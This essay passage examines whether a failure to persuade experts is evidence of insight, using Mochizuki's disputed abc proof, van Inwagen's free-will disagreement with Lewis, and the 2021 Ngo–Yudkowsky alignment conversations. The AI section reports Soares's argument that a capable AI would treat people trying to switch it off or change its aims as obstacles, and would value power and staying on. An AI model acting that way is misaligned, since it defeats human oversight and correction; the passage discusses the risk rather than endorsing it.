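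- 5 + 16 = 21. The primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, far more than 21.
- 5 + 27 = 32. The primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than 32.

The second equation is unusual because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3 and 32 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, and each repeated prime counts only once. Of the 3,044 such equations in which a and b are at most 100, only seven have a product smaller than c.

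The conjecture is that c is hardly ever much larger than the product. More precisely, for any exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01, c exceeds the product raised to that power only finitely many times. The equation 5 + 27 = 32 is an exception for 1.01, since the product is 30 and 30 to the power 1.01 is about 31.04. It isn't an exception for 1.02, which gives about 32.11.

A proof of the abc conjecture would settle many other questions in number theory, so mathematicians were very excited in 2012 when Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University, already famous for his brilliance, posted four papers claiming one. The papers ran to more than 500 pages and relied on about 500 pages of his earlier work. They used a theory he had invented for the purpose, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which had a large vocabulary of its own. Readers found pages of definitions, followed by long theorems whose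 proofs were little more than a statement that the theorems followed from the definitions.

Meetings to explain the theory didn't help much. After one at Oxford in 2015, Brian Conrad of Stanford wrote that a "cloud of fog" had seemed to come down over the audience. Within days, three mathematicians emailed him separately to say that they had followed the papers as far as the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper, and got stuck there.

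If the readers' only problem was unfamiliarity, it is striking that they got stuck in the same place, because unfamiliar readers would probably get lost in different places. But everybody agrees that Corollary 3.12 is the heart of the proof, so a reader who had missed the main idea might well notice there that they had missed it.

### The step that Scholze and Stix dispute

Scholze was one of the three. In March 2018 he and Jakob Stix, an expert in Mochizuki's field, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix came away convinced that there was no proof, and they explain why in *Why abc is still a conjecture*.

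A simplified version of their argument needs only two quantities. Mochizuki translates each abc equation into a question about an elliptic curve, which is a type of cubic equation. Let x be a measure of this curve that gets large when a, b and c contain high powers of primes, as 27 and 32 do. Let D be a quantity that depends, roughly, on which primes occur and not on how often they repeat. To prove the conjecture, Mochizuki has to show that x can't be much larger than D.

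He does this with two linked copies of the curve's arithmetic. The link matches an object of size x in one copy with several of its powers in the other, which have sizes x, 4x, 9x and so on. The number of powers depends on a prime that he chooses. For the prime 5 there are only two, and if we ignore error terms, the crucial inequality is:

−x ≤ the average of (D − x) and (2D − 4x)

The average is 1.5D − 2.5x, so it follows that x ≤ D, which is just what he needs. But Scholze and Stix think that his reasoning really supports a different inequality, without the 4:

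−x ≤ the average of (D − x) and (2D − x)

Now the x on the left cancels the x on the right, leaving 0 ≤ D, which is true but implies nothing about the abc conjecture.

Scholze and Stix drop the 4 because of how the copies are linked. The link matches an object with its powers, although they have different sizes. Comparing sizes across the link requires putting everything on one scale, and they think that doing this consistently removes the extra factors. In their diagram, six copies of the real numbers form a ring. If the factors stay in, going round the ring one way gives a different scale from going round the other. Stix compared this to Escher's staircase, which keeps climbing but ends below where it began.

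They raised this on the fourth day, and on the fifth Mochizuki answered that the diagram does fit together, up to a certain "blurring" that his theory allows. They replied in their report that blurring large enough to hide the mismatch would also make the inequality useless.

Scholze and Stix admit that they simplified Mochizuki's theory radically, often by treating identical copies of an object as one object. In their defense, they say that he accepted some of the simplifications and couldn't convince them that the others were illegitimate. They are also certain that the problem would remain if they put all the details back.

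### Mochizuki's answer

Mochizuki said that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood his theory, which depends on keeping certain objects distinct even when they look identical. He thought they had wrongly merged these objects. In his view, they hadn't taken enough time to reflect and were uncomfortable with new ways of thinking about familiar things. He wrote that colleagues reacted to their objections with astonishment and sometimes laughter. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (Mochizuki 2018), he complained that a draft of their report raised doubts "in a rather vague form without any rigorous proofs". Fesenko, one of his main supporters, says that they criticized an oversimplified theory of their own.

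His general point about keeping objects apart is sound, as a small example from Project LANA (2026) shows. The example compares the whole numbers with the polynomials whose coefficients are 0, 1 or 2, with 3 counting as 0. In both systems, everything other than zero is a product of primes, up to a minus sign. We can therefore pair off the two systems so that products always match products. But sums don't match, because 1 + 1 + 1 is 3 in one system and 0 in the other. Anyone who treated paired elements as the same would soon reach a contradiction through their own mistake. Some facts do carry over, however. Mochizuki's theory is about what carries over in much more complicated cases, though LANA warns that its example lacks many of the theory's important features.

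LANA, an international group trying to check the theory with Lean, gives Mochizuki stronger support on the ring of real numbers. It agrees with Scholze and Stix that their diagram doesn't fit together and that repairing it would ruin the proof. But as LANA reads him, Mochizuki calculates the size of one object in two ways, both on the same side of the link, and never compares sizes across it. If so, Scholze and Stix have refuted an argument he didn't make.

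This doesn't rescue the proof, because the two calculations have to be connected in the right way and LANA hasn't been able to prove that they are. Mochizuki's explanation relies partly on the claim that the output of one procedure is "linked" to its input. LANA points out that any two structures of this type can be matched up, so if "linked" means only that, the claim is empty. The word needs a more precise definition before anyone can write it in Lean.

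### After publication

The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the four papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. He was the journal's editor-in-chief when rumours of acceptance first spread in 2017, though editors generally stay out of decisions about their own work. Publication changed few minds. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes his remaining supporters as a small circle based in Kyoto and Nottingham. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in the theory.

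Some mathematicians think both sides are wrong. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that the proof needs many distinct versions of a certain structure and that Mochizuki never properly shows they exist. Joshi says Scholze and Stix noticed this gap but wrongly concluded that these versions can't exist.

LANA, which Kawakami also supports, has tried to make the disagreement precise. Its five core members include Hoshi, who took part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side, and Kiran Kedlaya, who said at the time that Scholze and Stix had found a way the argument couldn't possibly work. At their first long meeting, in February 2025, the members got stuck somewhere between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, at a point they came to call "the wall". It took them a year to state clearly what they didn't understand there.

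Mochizuki has begun his own formalization. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki 2026), he presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification. He has sent code to LANA that is meant to fill the gap, but it still contains many unproved pieces.

In July 2026 LANA declined to give a verdict. Many of its members, but not all, think the original papers contain no proof that anyone could formalize. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group can't yet tell whether there is a real gap or whether its members don't understand the theory deeply enough.

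### Checking a claim without sharing the insight

Mochizuki and his supporters claim special insight into a truth that able, well-informed opponents don't see, and argument hasn't conveyed it to them. According to the blog post *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, Fesenko has even argued that people should ignore the sceptical experts because they haven't studied the theory continuously for two years.

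Pessimism about testimonial understanding might seem to help Mochizuki. If nobody can pass on understanding by telling, he can't be blamed for failing to pass on his. His readers may also lack the background they need, as Newton did after the angel's visit.

A proof only has to let its readers confirm that each step follows, even if they don't gain the author's insight. Experts accepted Alpöge's proof within days, although he couldn't explain it to anyone. Most experts still don't accept the proof that Mochizuki and his colleagues have been explaining since 2012. Mochizuki would need to convince them that one particular step is valid, which they could accept without seeing the theory as he does.

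People can also check a proof in this way without a computer, but only if they know exactly what it claims. LANA was stuck for a year, which shows how much understanding that can take. The checker doesn't need the author's insight, but somebody has to turn the argument into statements precise enough to check, which may be most of the work when the theory is unfamiliar.

Length alone is no longer much of an excuse for not formalizing a proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model finished a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, working from a 1995 account of the original argument. Mochizuki could fairly answer that specialists had already made the Fermat argument clear to one another, while only a few people know his theory well enough to translate it into Lean. He could add that the lack of a formal proof doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

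If his group produces complete code that passes Buzzard's tests, Scholze and Stix will have to accept that the abc conjecture is true, even if they still find the theory baffling. Until then, Mochizuki's record gives other mathematicians some reason to keep looking at Corollary 3.12, but not enough to take the conjecture as proved on his word.

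## A philosopher who could not convince his equal

Philosophers have no program like Lean to settle their disputes. When two disagree about free will, they can only keep explaining, and sometimes one runs out of things to say without convincing the other. This happened to the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen with David Lewis, one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996), van Inwagen suggested that he might have an insight he couldn't communicate to Lewis.

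He made the suggestion hesitantly, about a man he admired. Unlike Mochizuki, he agreed that his critic had understood him perfectly. His case is therefore a good test of whether pessimism about testimonial understanding supports claims of special insight.

### The argument Lewis understood

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists think they couldn't. Lewis was a compatibilist. Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist, and his argument, which he defends in *Three Arguments for incompatibilism* (1983), goes roughly like this:

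1. If determinism is true, everything you do follows from the remote past and the laws of nature.
2. You can't change the remote past.
3. You can't change the laws of nature.
4. So if determinism is true, you can never do anything other than what you actually do.

*Are We Free to Break the Laws?* was Lewis's reply. Lewis imagines that determinism is true and that he has just left his hand resting on his desk. He says he could have raised it. If he had, some small event just beforehand would have broken one of the actual laws. So he was able to do something that, if he had done it, would have meant a law had been broken, but neither he nor his hand would have broken it. Breaking a law himself would take a far more remarkable ability, like being able to throw a stone faster than light. Lewis claimed only the first ability, and thought that free will required nothing more.

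Van Inwagen thinks nobody has even the modest ability under determinism. He called Lewis's paper "wonderful", but according to a review of his collected essays, *Thinking about Free Will*, one of the main things he argues is that Lewis's reply fails. After many conversations and a long correspondence, each man knew exactly where the other disagreed with him, and neither changed his mind.

### An insight he couldn't communicate

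Lewis also rejected two of van Inwagen's other firm beliefs, that unrealized possibilities aren't physical objects and that people aren't extended in time as they are in space. In 1996 van Inwagen wrote that he was confident of all three beliefs and thought he was justified in holding them. But he found it hard to say how he could be justified when a philosopher of Lewis's ability knew every argument for them and thought they were false. His "best guess" was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis, for all his merits, lacked. He thought it had to be incommunicable, because he had done everything he could to communicate it.

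He added that this guess might be wrong. He was sure only that the question had some good answer, because otherwise he would have to give up nearly every philosophical belief he had. The same problem arises in politics. For example, able and well-informed people disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder, and few of them give up their opinions as a result.

Van Inwagen was mainly interested in religion. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford had said that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and van Inwagen complained that people used this principle against religious belief and hardly anything else. If evidence means what a court or laboratory can examine, he argued, it doesn't justify most philosophical or political beliefs either, since people would agree about them more if it did. If it also includes incommunicable insight, nobody can be confident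 that religious believers don't have some. He saw, then, that anyone could use this defence, but he used it to show that critics of religion applied a double standard and didn't claim that it justified any particular belief.

An incommunicable insight sounds like what pessimists say nobody can pass on. In Burnyeat's phrase, van Inwagen could tell Lewis that a connection existed but couldn't see it for him. But unlike the boy whose house burned down, or Newton after the angel's visit, Lewis had all the background he needed. He could state van Inwagen's argument, say what followed from it and explain which premise he doubted and why. He grasped the argument without believing its conclusion, as a historian can grasp Galileo's theory of the tides. Lewis missed something only if van Inwagen is right about free will, in which case he failed to see that a premise was true.

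### Van Inwagen's later doubts

Van Inwagen returned to the case in *We're Right. They're Wrong*, a chapter of *Disagreement*, edited by Feldman and Warfield (2010). He started from the plausible principle that the same evidence can't make it rational for one person to accept a claim and for another to deny it. On that principle, if he and Lewis had the same evidence, at least one of them was being irrational. He didn't believe this of Lewis and was unwilling to believe it of himself. The obvious way to avoid both conclusions was to suppose that he had evidence Lewis lacked.

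People do seem to have evidence that they can't put into words. Van Inwagen sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and can't explain how he knows. Mathematicians are often certain that something is true before they can prove it. Philosophers also often cite chicken sexers, who supposedly sort male chicks from female ones without being able to say how, though van Inwagen isn't sure such people exist.

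These examples make incommunicable evidence believable because there is usually some way to check it. His wife can say whether she is angry, the mathematician may find a proof, and the chicks' sex becomes obvious as they grow. We would trust someone who was usually right about such things even if he could never explain how he knew. Nobody has a similar way to check who was right about free will, so van Inwagen has no record of successes to point to.

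Van Inwagen tried to describe how he could have an insight that Lewis lacked without being a better philosopher. Perhaps some accident of his brain, a "neural quirk", let him see that one claim followed from another, although Lewis's mind was just as reliable in general. This would be a modest claim about one disagreement, but van Inwagen disagrees with able philosophers about many things. If the same quirk makes him right every time, it looks more like superior ability than an accident. If a different quirk is responsible each time, it is a remarkable coincidence that they all occur in one person, and, as he puts it, "that person happens to be me".

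He concluded that he and Lewis more plausibly had the same evidence, in which case either both were rational or neither was. But if that evidence had pointed towards incompatibilism, it would have pointed Lewis there too. He imagines Clifford's ghost telling him that if something other than the evidence settled his opinion, he might as well have tossed a coin. At the end of the chapter he can't answer the ghost, but he still won't give up his beliefs.

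He is honest to stop here, but in doing so he withdraws most of the support he had given to claims of special insight. He is still tempted by the idea of an insight that cannot be communicated, but says that in the end it is hard to believe.

### The dean on the quad

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Richard Feldman describes a class he taught in which believers and atheists discussed their differences at length and decided that reasonable people could disagree. Feldman, an atheist, wanted to know whether they could all be reasonable once they had heard each other out. He allows that they might have private evidence. A believer may have a strong sense that the arguments, taken together, favour God's existence, and an atheist may have an equally strong sense that they don't.

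He compares this with ordinary sight. You and I are looking out of a window at a quad. I seem to see the dean standing in the middle of it, and you see nobody there. We both have good eyesight and neither of us is joking. Before we speak, each of us is reasonable to believe what we seem to see. Once we have compared notes, we know that something has gone wrong with one of us, but not with whom. Feldman thinks we should both suspend judgment, and that I can't insist the dean is there just because the experience of seeing him is mine.

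He sums up the principle as "evidence of evidence is evidence". Suppose one detective has a strong case against Lefty and another has an equally strong case against Righty, and only one person committed the crime. When each detective learns that the other's case is as good as her own, she should stop being sure that her suspect is guilty.

The principle avoids the problem that insights are hard to communicate. Van Inwagen can't give Lewis his insight, but he can tell Lewis that he has one, and Lewis can tell him that the argument seems to him, just as clearly, to fail. Even the strictest pessimist should accept that each can know this on the other's word. Each man then needs a reason to think his own impression is the accurate one, and the strength of that impression isn't enough, since the other man's may be equally strong.

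Van Inwagen could answer that Lewis had no rival insight and just failed to see something. If I see a wren in a hedge and you don't, I needn't doubt my eyes, because wrens are easy to miss. The dean is different because anyone with good eyesight would expect to see a man standing on an open lawn. So it matters how easy the supposed insight is to miss. Lewis was about as likely as anybody to notice a good argument about free will, and he had considered this one for years. He also had his own account of where it went wrong, so his case is more like looking at the lawn and seeing nobody there than like missing a wren.

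Other philosophers deny that the disagreement is relevant at all. The blog post *Reasonable Disagreement* defends van Inwagen, and in the discussion below it the post's author considers van Inwagen's dispute with Lewis about how things persist through time. Lewis's reasons concern what it is for an object to have a property such as a shape. The premise "Lewis and van Inwagen disagree" would add no support to either man's argument and would be an "idle cog" in it.

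That is true of the argument, but people can also make mistakes in judging arguments. Hilary Kornblith's chapter in the volume by Feldman and Warfield uses David Christensen's example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share and get different answers. The disagreement gives each of them a good reason to suspect a mistake and redo the sum, even though the other's answer isn't a step in it.

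The friends will soon find the mistake, but Kornblith points out that philosophers who have gone over the arguments for years can't expect another look to help. He concludes that most philosophical beliefs that one's equals reject aren't justified, including his own views on justification. Feldman is more comfortable with this result than van Inwagen is. He told the University of Rochester that people shouldn't be afraid to suspend judgment.

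### Guided by one's own intuitions

Ralph Wedgwood gives the best answer to Feldman, in another chapter of the same book. He writes about moral disagreement but thinks the point is general. He agrees that an intuition isn't more reliable than anyone else's merely because it is his. But his own intuition can lead him directly to a belief, without his thinking about the intuition. With somebody else's, he has to form a belief about the intuition first and then work out what to make of it, as a chemist does with litmus paper.

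So someone who has an intuition is thinking about the subject and not about himself, and Wedgwood isn't recommending that anyone reason "I'm me, and he's not; so I'm probably right". The person with the intuition reasons that determinism rules out free will, that Lewis denies this, and that Lewis is therefore probably mistaken. If this is reasonable, Lewis can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion in the same way. Each may even agree that the other is rational, although at least one of them is wrong.

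How far this goes depends on what each had reason to think beforehand. Before hearing Lewis's opinion, van Inwagen might ask how likely Lewis is to be right about free will, and how likely he is to be right if they disagree. The second probability can be much lower, because van Inwagen might expect Lewis to be right only because he expects him to agree. Wedgwood therefore thinks that a disagreement can be a good reason to think less of someone's judgment. If Wedgwood learned that he would one day admire policemen for torturing suspects, he would conclude that his moral judgment was going to get worse.

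The torture example is convincing because almost everybody is more certain that such policemen are not admirable than that their own judgment will stay sound. Incompatibilism is far less certain. Van Inwagen also had so much evidence of Lewis's ability that he could not reasonably take one disagreement as a sign that Lewis was bad at thinking about free will. Wedgwood allows that we should often become less confident when somebody disagrees with us, and this looks like one of those times.

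His defence also doesn't extend to the claim of special insight. An intuition about the world might lead van Inwagen directly to the claim that determinism rules out free will, but the claim that he has an insight Lewis lacks is about two people's minds. He could infer the second claim from the first, by reasoning that since incompatibilism is true and he sees that it is, he must have an insight. But then he can't use the insight as a further reason to believe in incompatibilism.

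Wedgwood's answer doesn't help anyone else, either. A student who reads both men and has no strong intuition of her own has only their two reports. Van Inwagen's intuition can't guide her directly any more than Lewis's can, so the symmetry that Feldman described is complete for her. Someone outside a field who wonders whether to believe Mochizuki about the abc conjecture, or Yudkowsky about AI, is in the same position. Outsiders need evidence that the speaker has an insight, even though the insight itself may give the speaker a reason for his belief.

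### The feeling of seeing it

The post defending van Inwagen weakens its own case by conceding that philosophers rely partly on incommunicable insights, or on mistaken states that they can't distinguish from insights. If so, the sense of seeing something clearly deserves only as much trust as its past accuracy supports.

Hazlett separates this sense from understanding itself. Suppose you pull out of your driveway and the car lurches and strains. You suddenly realize that the parking brake is on, and you feel the satisfaction of having worked it out. He thinks this feeling is a result of your understanding and not part of it. In easy cases, as when you find the dog beside the chewed pillow, you understand without any such feeling.

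A result can still be evidence of its cause, as smoke is evidence of fire. But the feeling of understanding would be good evidence of understanding only if people seldom had it when they were wrong, and Grimm's example of the unplugged refrigerator shows that a mistake can feel just like understanding.

J. D. Trout, a philosopher of science, argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that people often feel they understand something when they are wrong. Scientists and laypeople both treat this feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct. Trout attributes it partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once we know about it, so almost any story leading up to it feels like an explanation. He thinks the history of science is full of counterfeit understanding, and that the feeling is a useful guide only when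 the explanation happens to be accurate.

*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, reports 12 studies of how well people judge their own understanding. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood 48 items, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of the items worked, such as a cylinder lock or a helicopter, and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that tested real understanding of the device, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Their ratings fell. After reading an expert's explanation, they rated their new understanding higher, so the earlier drop wasn't just a general loss of confidence.

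Later studies in the series found that people were much better at judging how well they knew other things, such as the capitals of countries, the steps of familiar procedures and the plots of films. You can easily check whether you know a capital by trying to name it. With a lock, people may think they already have an explanation when they are only familiar with the parts or could work it out with the lock in front of them. The Harvard physics students who thought they had learned more from the lecture made a similar mistake.

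These results don't apply neatly to van Inwagen, who, unlike the graduate students, had explained his argument many times in print without losing confidence in it. But he could explain only the argument, which Lewis also understood. He couldn't explain the supposed insight, so he can't test it by trying to write it down.

C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) adds that other people can produce the feeling deliberately. Nobody can investigate everything forever, so we tend to stop when a matter seems clear. According to Nguyen, this makes us vulnerable to anyone who can make a system of ideas feel clearer than it is. Real understanding makes it easier to classify things, see connections, explain new cases and tell others about them. A conspiracy theory can imitate all of this. Its believers can quickly say who was behind any event and why. The inventor of such a theory has an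 advantage over an honest inquirer, because the theory doesn't have to fit the facts.

Nobody designed incompatibilism to mislead van Inwagen with a feeling of clarity, and Lewis's view may feel equally clear to a compatibilist. But Nguyen's argument affects how we should use Hills's list of abilities. Someone who can easily explain every new case may have grasped something true, or may have a system that produces explanations easily. To tell which, we have to check some of the explanations against something outside the system.

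### What a failed explanation is evidence of

A speaker's own sense of insight is weak evidence that he is right, and his failure to persuade people may not help us decide either. He might expect others to miss something difficult that he has really seen, but he should also expect to fail if he is simply wrong.

Some illustrative numbers make this easier to think about. Imagine 1,000 people who claim a special insight and try to explain it to able, well-informed listeners. Suppose that 20% of them really have one. Suppose also that explanations fail to persuade 70% of the time when the speaker has the insight, and 95% of the time when he doesn't. This gives the following results:

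| | Explanation fails | Explanation succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real insight | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No insight | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 speakers who fail, 140 (about 16%) have a real insight. Before hearing how the explanation went, we would have put the chance at 20%, so failure has lowered it slightly. Of the 100 who succeed, 60 have a real insight, so success would have raised the chance to 60%.

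Pessimism gives us a reason to increase the 70%, because if understanding is hard to pass on, speakers with real insight will fail more often. If they fail 90% of the time, the chance that a speaker who has failed has a real insight is 180 out of 940, or about 19%. If they fail 95% of the time, just as often as everyone else, the chance is 190 out of 950, or 20%, the same as before we knew the speaker had failed. Failure is then not evidence either way. Pessimism can't raise the chance above 20% just by making failure excusable. For that, failure would have to be more common among speakers who have an insight than among those who don't.

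Mistaken speakers could persuade able listeners more easily than speakers who are right. Nguyen's conspiracy theorist has a story made to be convincing, while someone with a real discovery may have to tell people things they find strange. If only 50% of speakers without insight failed, 400 of them would fail, along with the original 140 who had insight, and failure would raise the chance of insight from 20% to about 26%. But anyone who argues this way needs evidence that mistaken speakers do persuade more easily. Pessimism doesn't supply it, because it isn't a claim about how persuasive mistakes are.

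A beginner's failure to see the point is weak evidence against the speaker, and Lewis's is much stronger, because understanding comes more easily to listeners with the right background. If speakers with a real insight would fail to persuade a listener like Lewis only 40% of the time, and the other figures stay the same, failing to persuade him lowers the chance that the speaker has a real insight to about 10%. When a speaker says that even the best-prepared people can't see the point, their disagreement should count most against him, though he may think it shows how deep the insight is.

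Pessimism can explain why Lewis didn't come to see what van Inwagen thinks he sees, but it isn't needed to explain why Lewis refused to believe it. A person can be persuaded of something without understanding it. Even if pessimism is true and van Inwagen had an insight, Lewis could in principle have come to know that incompatibilism is true by taking van Inwagen's word for it. He didn't, because he had no good reason to trust van Inwagen's judgment about free will over his own.

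Pessimism can therefore excuse a failure to persuade, but it can't make that failure evidence of insight. A speaker who wants outsiders to believe that he has an insight needs to offer something that would be more likely if he had it than if he didn't, such as a correct prediction that his critics thought unlikely, or a solution to a problem that they agree is hard. The mathematician with a hunch can hope to find a proof. It is hard to think of anything similar that van Inwagen could offer about free will, and he never claimed that Lewis's disagreement was a point in his own favour.

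## Two AI researchers who talked for days

Van Inwagen never doubted that Lewis had understood him, but Eliezer Yudkowsky was much less sure that Richard Ngo had understood him. In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, had several long text conversations on the chat platform Discord. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, hosted the conversations and published them almost complete, so we can check what each man managed to explain to the other.

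Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September. Yudkowsky said that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend, is extremely difficult. He said that some people seem to disagree, and that he hoped he and Ngo could settle the matter that day.

Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily powerful AI would be very hard, but he thought people might never have to do it alone. An AI might come to understand the world much better than we do, and help with alignment research, before any AI was good at pursuing large goals of its own. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could already do some reasoning and showed little sign of pursuing goals.

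Yudkowsky thought these abilities were much harder to separate than they looked. Nobody could make a system excellent at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones just by never training it on blue cars, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought the same was true of doing world-changing research and taking over the world. He allowed that an AI might prove the abc conjecture by memorizing a huge number of shallow patterns, but he couldn't think of any theorem whose proof would save the world.

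### Steering towards outcomes

Yudkowsky calls what these abilities have in common consequentialism. In ethics the word means the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. He uses it for a way of choosing what to do:

1. consider the possible actions
2. predict what each would lead to
3. score those outcomes
4. take the action with the best score

When the outcomes are uncertain, the score is the action's expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose catching a train is worth 10 to a traveller and missing it is worth 0. The bus gives her a 60% chance of catching it, so its expected utility is 6. A taxi gives her a 95% chance, which is worth 9.5, but the fare costs her the equivalent of 3, so the taxi scores 6.5 and she should take it.

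Yudkowsky doesn't think a mind has to do this calculation. A cat that starts from a different corner of the room moves differently and still catches the mouse. It may never compare plans, but evolution and the cat's own past failures have adjusted its brain so that its movements tend to catch mice. Yudkowsky counts that as a rudimentary form of consequentialism.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time and moderated the conversations, wrote the clearest account of why this might be dangerous. He imagines a plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time anyone tries it. To be that reliable, the plan would have to include ways to spot obstacles and get round them. He compares it to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, refocusing when it meets fog and changing direction when it meets a mirror. People trying to switch an AI off are like the fog, and people trying to change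 its aims are like the mirror. We would want the AI to overcome every obstacle except the ones we put in its way, which Soares thinks is unnatural to ask for. Being good at hitting targets also doesn't determine which target the AI aims at, and having more power and staying switched on would be useful for almost any aim.

Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. He added that it certainly conveyed the point to him, but that he already knew it. In Boyd's terms, his understanding was easy.

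Yudkowsky's claim that capable minds steer towards outcomes as if weighing them was about the AIs that people are likely to build first, using something like present methods. He rejected the stronger claim that any capable mind must work this way. He said that very little is true of every possible mind, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He also asked readers not to call consequentialism his main idea, since he talked about it so much only because people kept getting stuck on it.

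### How to take money from someone with circular preferences

One argument for thinking in terms of expected utility is that anyone whose choices don't fit together can be made to lose out. Suppose Clara prefers an orange to an apple, a pear to an orange, and an apple to a pear. She will pay £1 to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple and £30, and a trader makes her three offers:

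- She pays £1 and swaps her apple for an orange, leaving her with £29.
- She pays £1 and swaps the orange for a pear, leaving her with £28.
- She pays £1 and swaps the pear for an apple, leaving her with £27.

Clara has her apple back and is £3 poorer. After ten rounds she has the apple and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

No set of numbers can represent what Clara wants. An orange would need a higher number than an apple, a pear a higher number than an orange, and an apple a higher number than a pear, so an apple would need a higher number than itself. This trick wouldn't work on her if she gave each fruit a fixed value and paid only to swap for one she valued more.

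Yudkowsky's own example was someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, swaps it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples. He thinks that training an AI to stop wasting resources like this will gradually make its choices fit together, even if nobody gives it a formula for expected utility. He calls this coherence and compares it to photons lining up in a laser.

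The money pump shows that circular preferences can be expensive, but it doesn't establish that powerful AI is dangerous. Clara could remember that she has already paid to get rid of this apple, and stop trading. Coherent preferences can also be about anything, so someone who cares only about keeping her promises, or about doing as she is told, can have them.

Yudkowsky would answer that to do anything powerful enough to prevent a disaster, an AI has to steer real events past many obstacles. That may be right, but it is a claim about AI and the world that doesn't follow from the argument about fruit.

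When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again the following week, Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. Yudkowsky replied that its sense of honour might help it reach a destination. Ngo pointed out that people don't usually think of their moral instincts, such as the instinct not to kill, in this way. Yudkowsky said that people were failing to notice their own consequentialism, and that this was not an exception to it. That may be right, but it leaves unclear what would count as an exception.

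### Look at the water

Before the first session ended, Yudkowsky said he might not be able to explain his view of how minds work, because it was hard to put into a form that another person would absorb and use. He said people might need homework exercises to see one structure appearing in many places, because telling them about it hadn't worked, but he hadn't figured out what the exercises were.

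In the second session Yudkowsky compared his listeners to students in a story by the physicist Richard Feynman. They had learned that light becomes polarized when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but hadn't realized that this applied to sunlight reflecting off water. He also compared consequentialism to the fact that numbers can be added in any order. Some children see this from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 alone, while others need to see it with apples on a table, and then again with money. He remembered being young enough to count "5, 6, 7" when adding 3 to 5, and to think there might be a clever way to really get 7.

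He had needed examples himself to grasp the general idea of a process that steers towards outcomes. Human intelligence and evolution weren't enough, and he understood it only when he wrote a story about time travel in which events had to arrange themselves so that history stayed consistent. Later he told people to picture a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs always led to more paperclips, hoping they would see that the danger didn't depend on anything like a human mind. He thought this failed because his readers hadn't worked through the same examples.

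Ngo offered to stop arguing and just try to learn, and asked where the belief had come from. Yudkowsky said that talking people out of an idea was like talking someone out of a perpetual motion machine, only to see them design a more complicated one. The following week he told Ngo that to hold the concept of utility as Yudkowsky did, "you would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". But he then suggested one, which was to find a way to pump money from an agent whose choices supposedly couldn't fit expected utility, and to do this a few dozen times.

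He also suspected that most people in Ngo's circle had never experienced a simple generalization that kept covering unexpected cases. Much of his own knowledge came from using such generalizations, so trying to convey its real source "feels doomed". In a later conversation with Ngo in the series, Yudkowsky said something similar about science. He thinks real scientists pass it down to their students through rare lineages of apprenticeship, while universities full of papers and exams may produce very little of it.

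Yudkowsky had come close to pessimism about testimonial understanding, and the exercises he wanted would count as what Hills calls propagation. But the comparison with perpetual motion assumes that he is right. A physics teacher can show that perpetual motion machines fail, whereas nobody had shown that Ngo's proposals would.

### Ngo's doubt about abstractions

Ngo accepted that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous. He doubted that we could learn much from the idea about the AIs that would come before such an AI, and thought Yudkowsky had already made a similar mistake.

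In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. AI then advanced quickly for the more mundane reason that researchers trained large networks with much more computing power. Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky had relied too much on one powerful abstraction without giving enough weight to the real-world details that complicate it.

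Yudkowsky replied that the abstraction wasn't to blame. He compared himself to someone who works out how an app will cope with a million users, when the company will fail long before then because it can't hire enough programmers. The reasoning may be good, but it is about the wrong subject. He still believed that a sufficiently advanced AI would improve itself recursively, but he had not meant this to describe how AI would reach human level.

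Ngo answered that anyone who uses such reasoning to predict what will happen also assumes that nothing else will get in the way first. If that assumption is false, the prediction is wrong even if the abstraction is fine. Yudkowsky agreed and said it was important to state such assumptions. His only objection was that the possibility of a surprise is no reason to expect a particular, helpful one.

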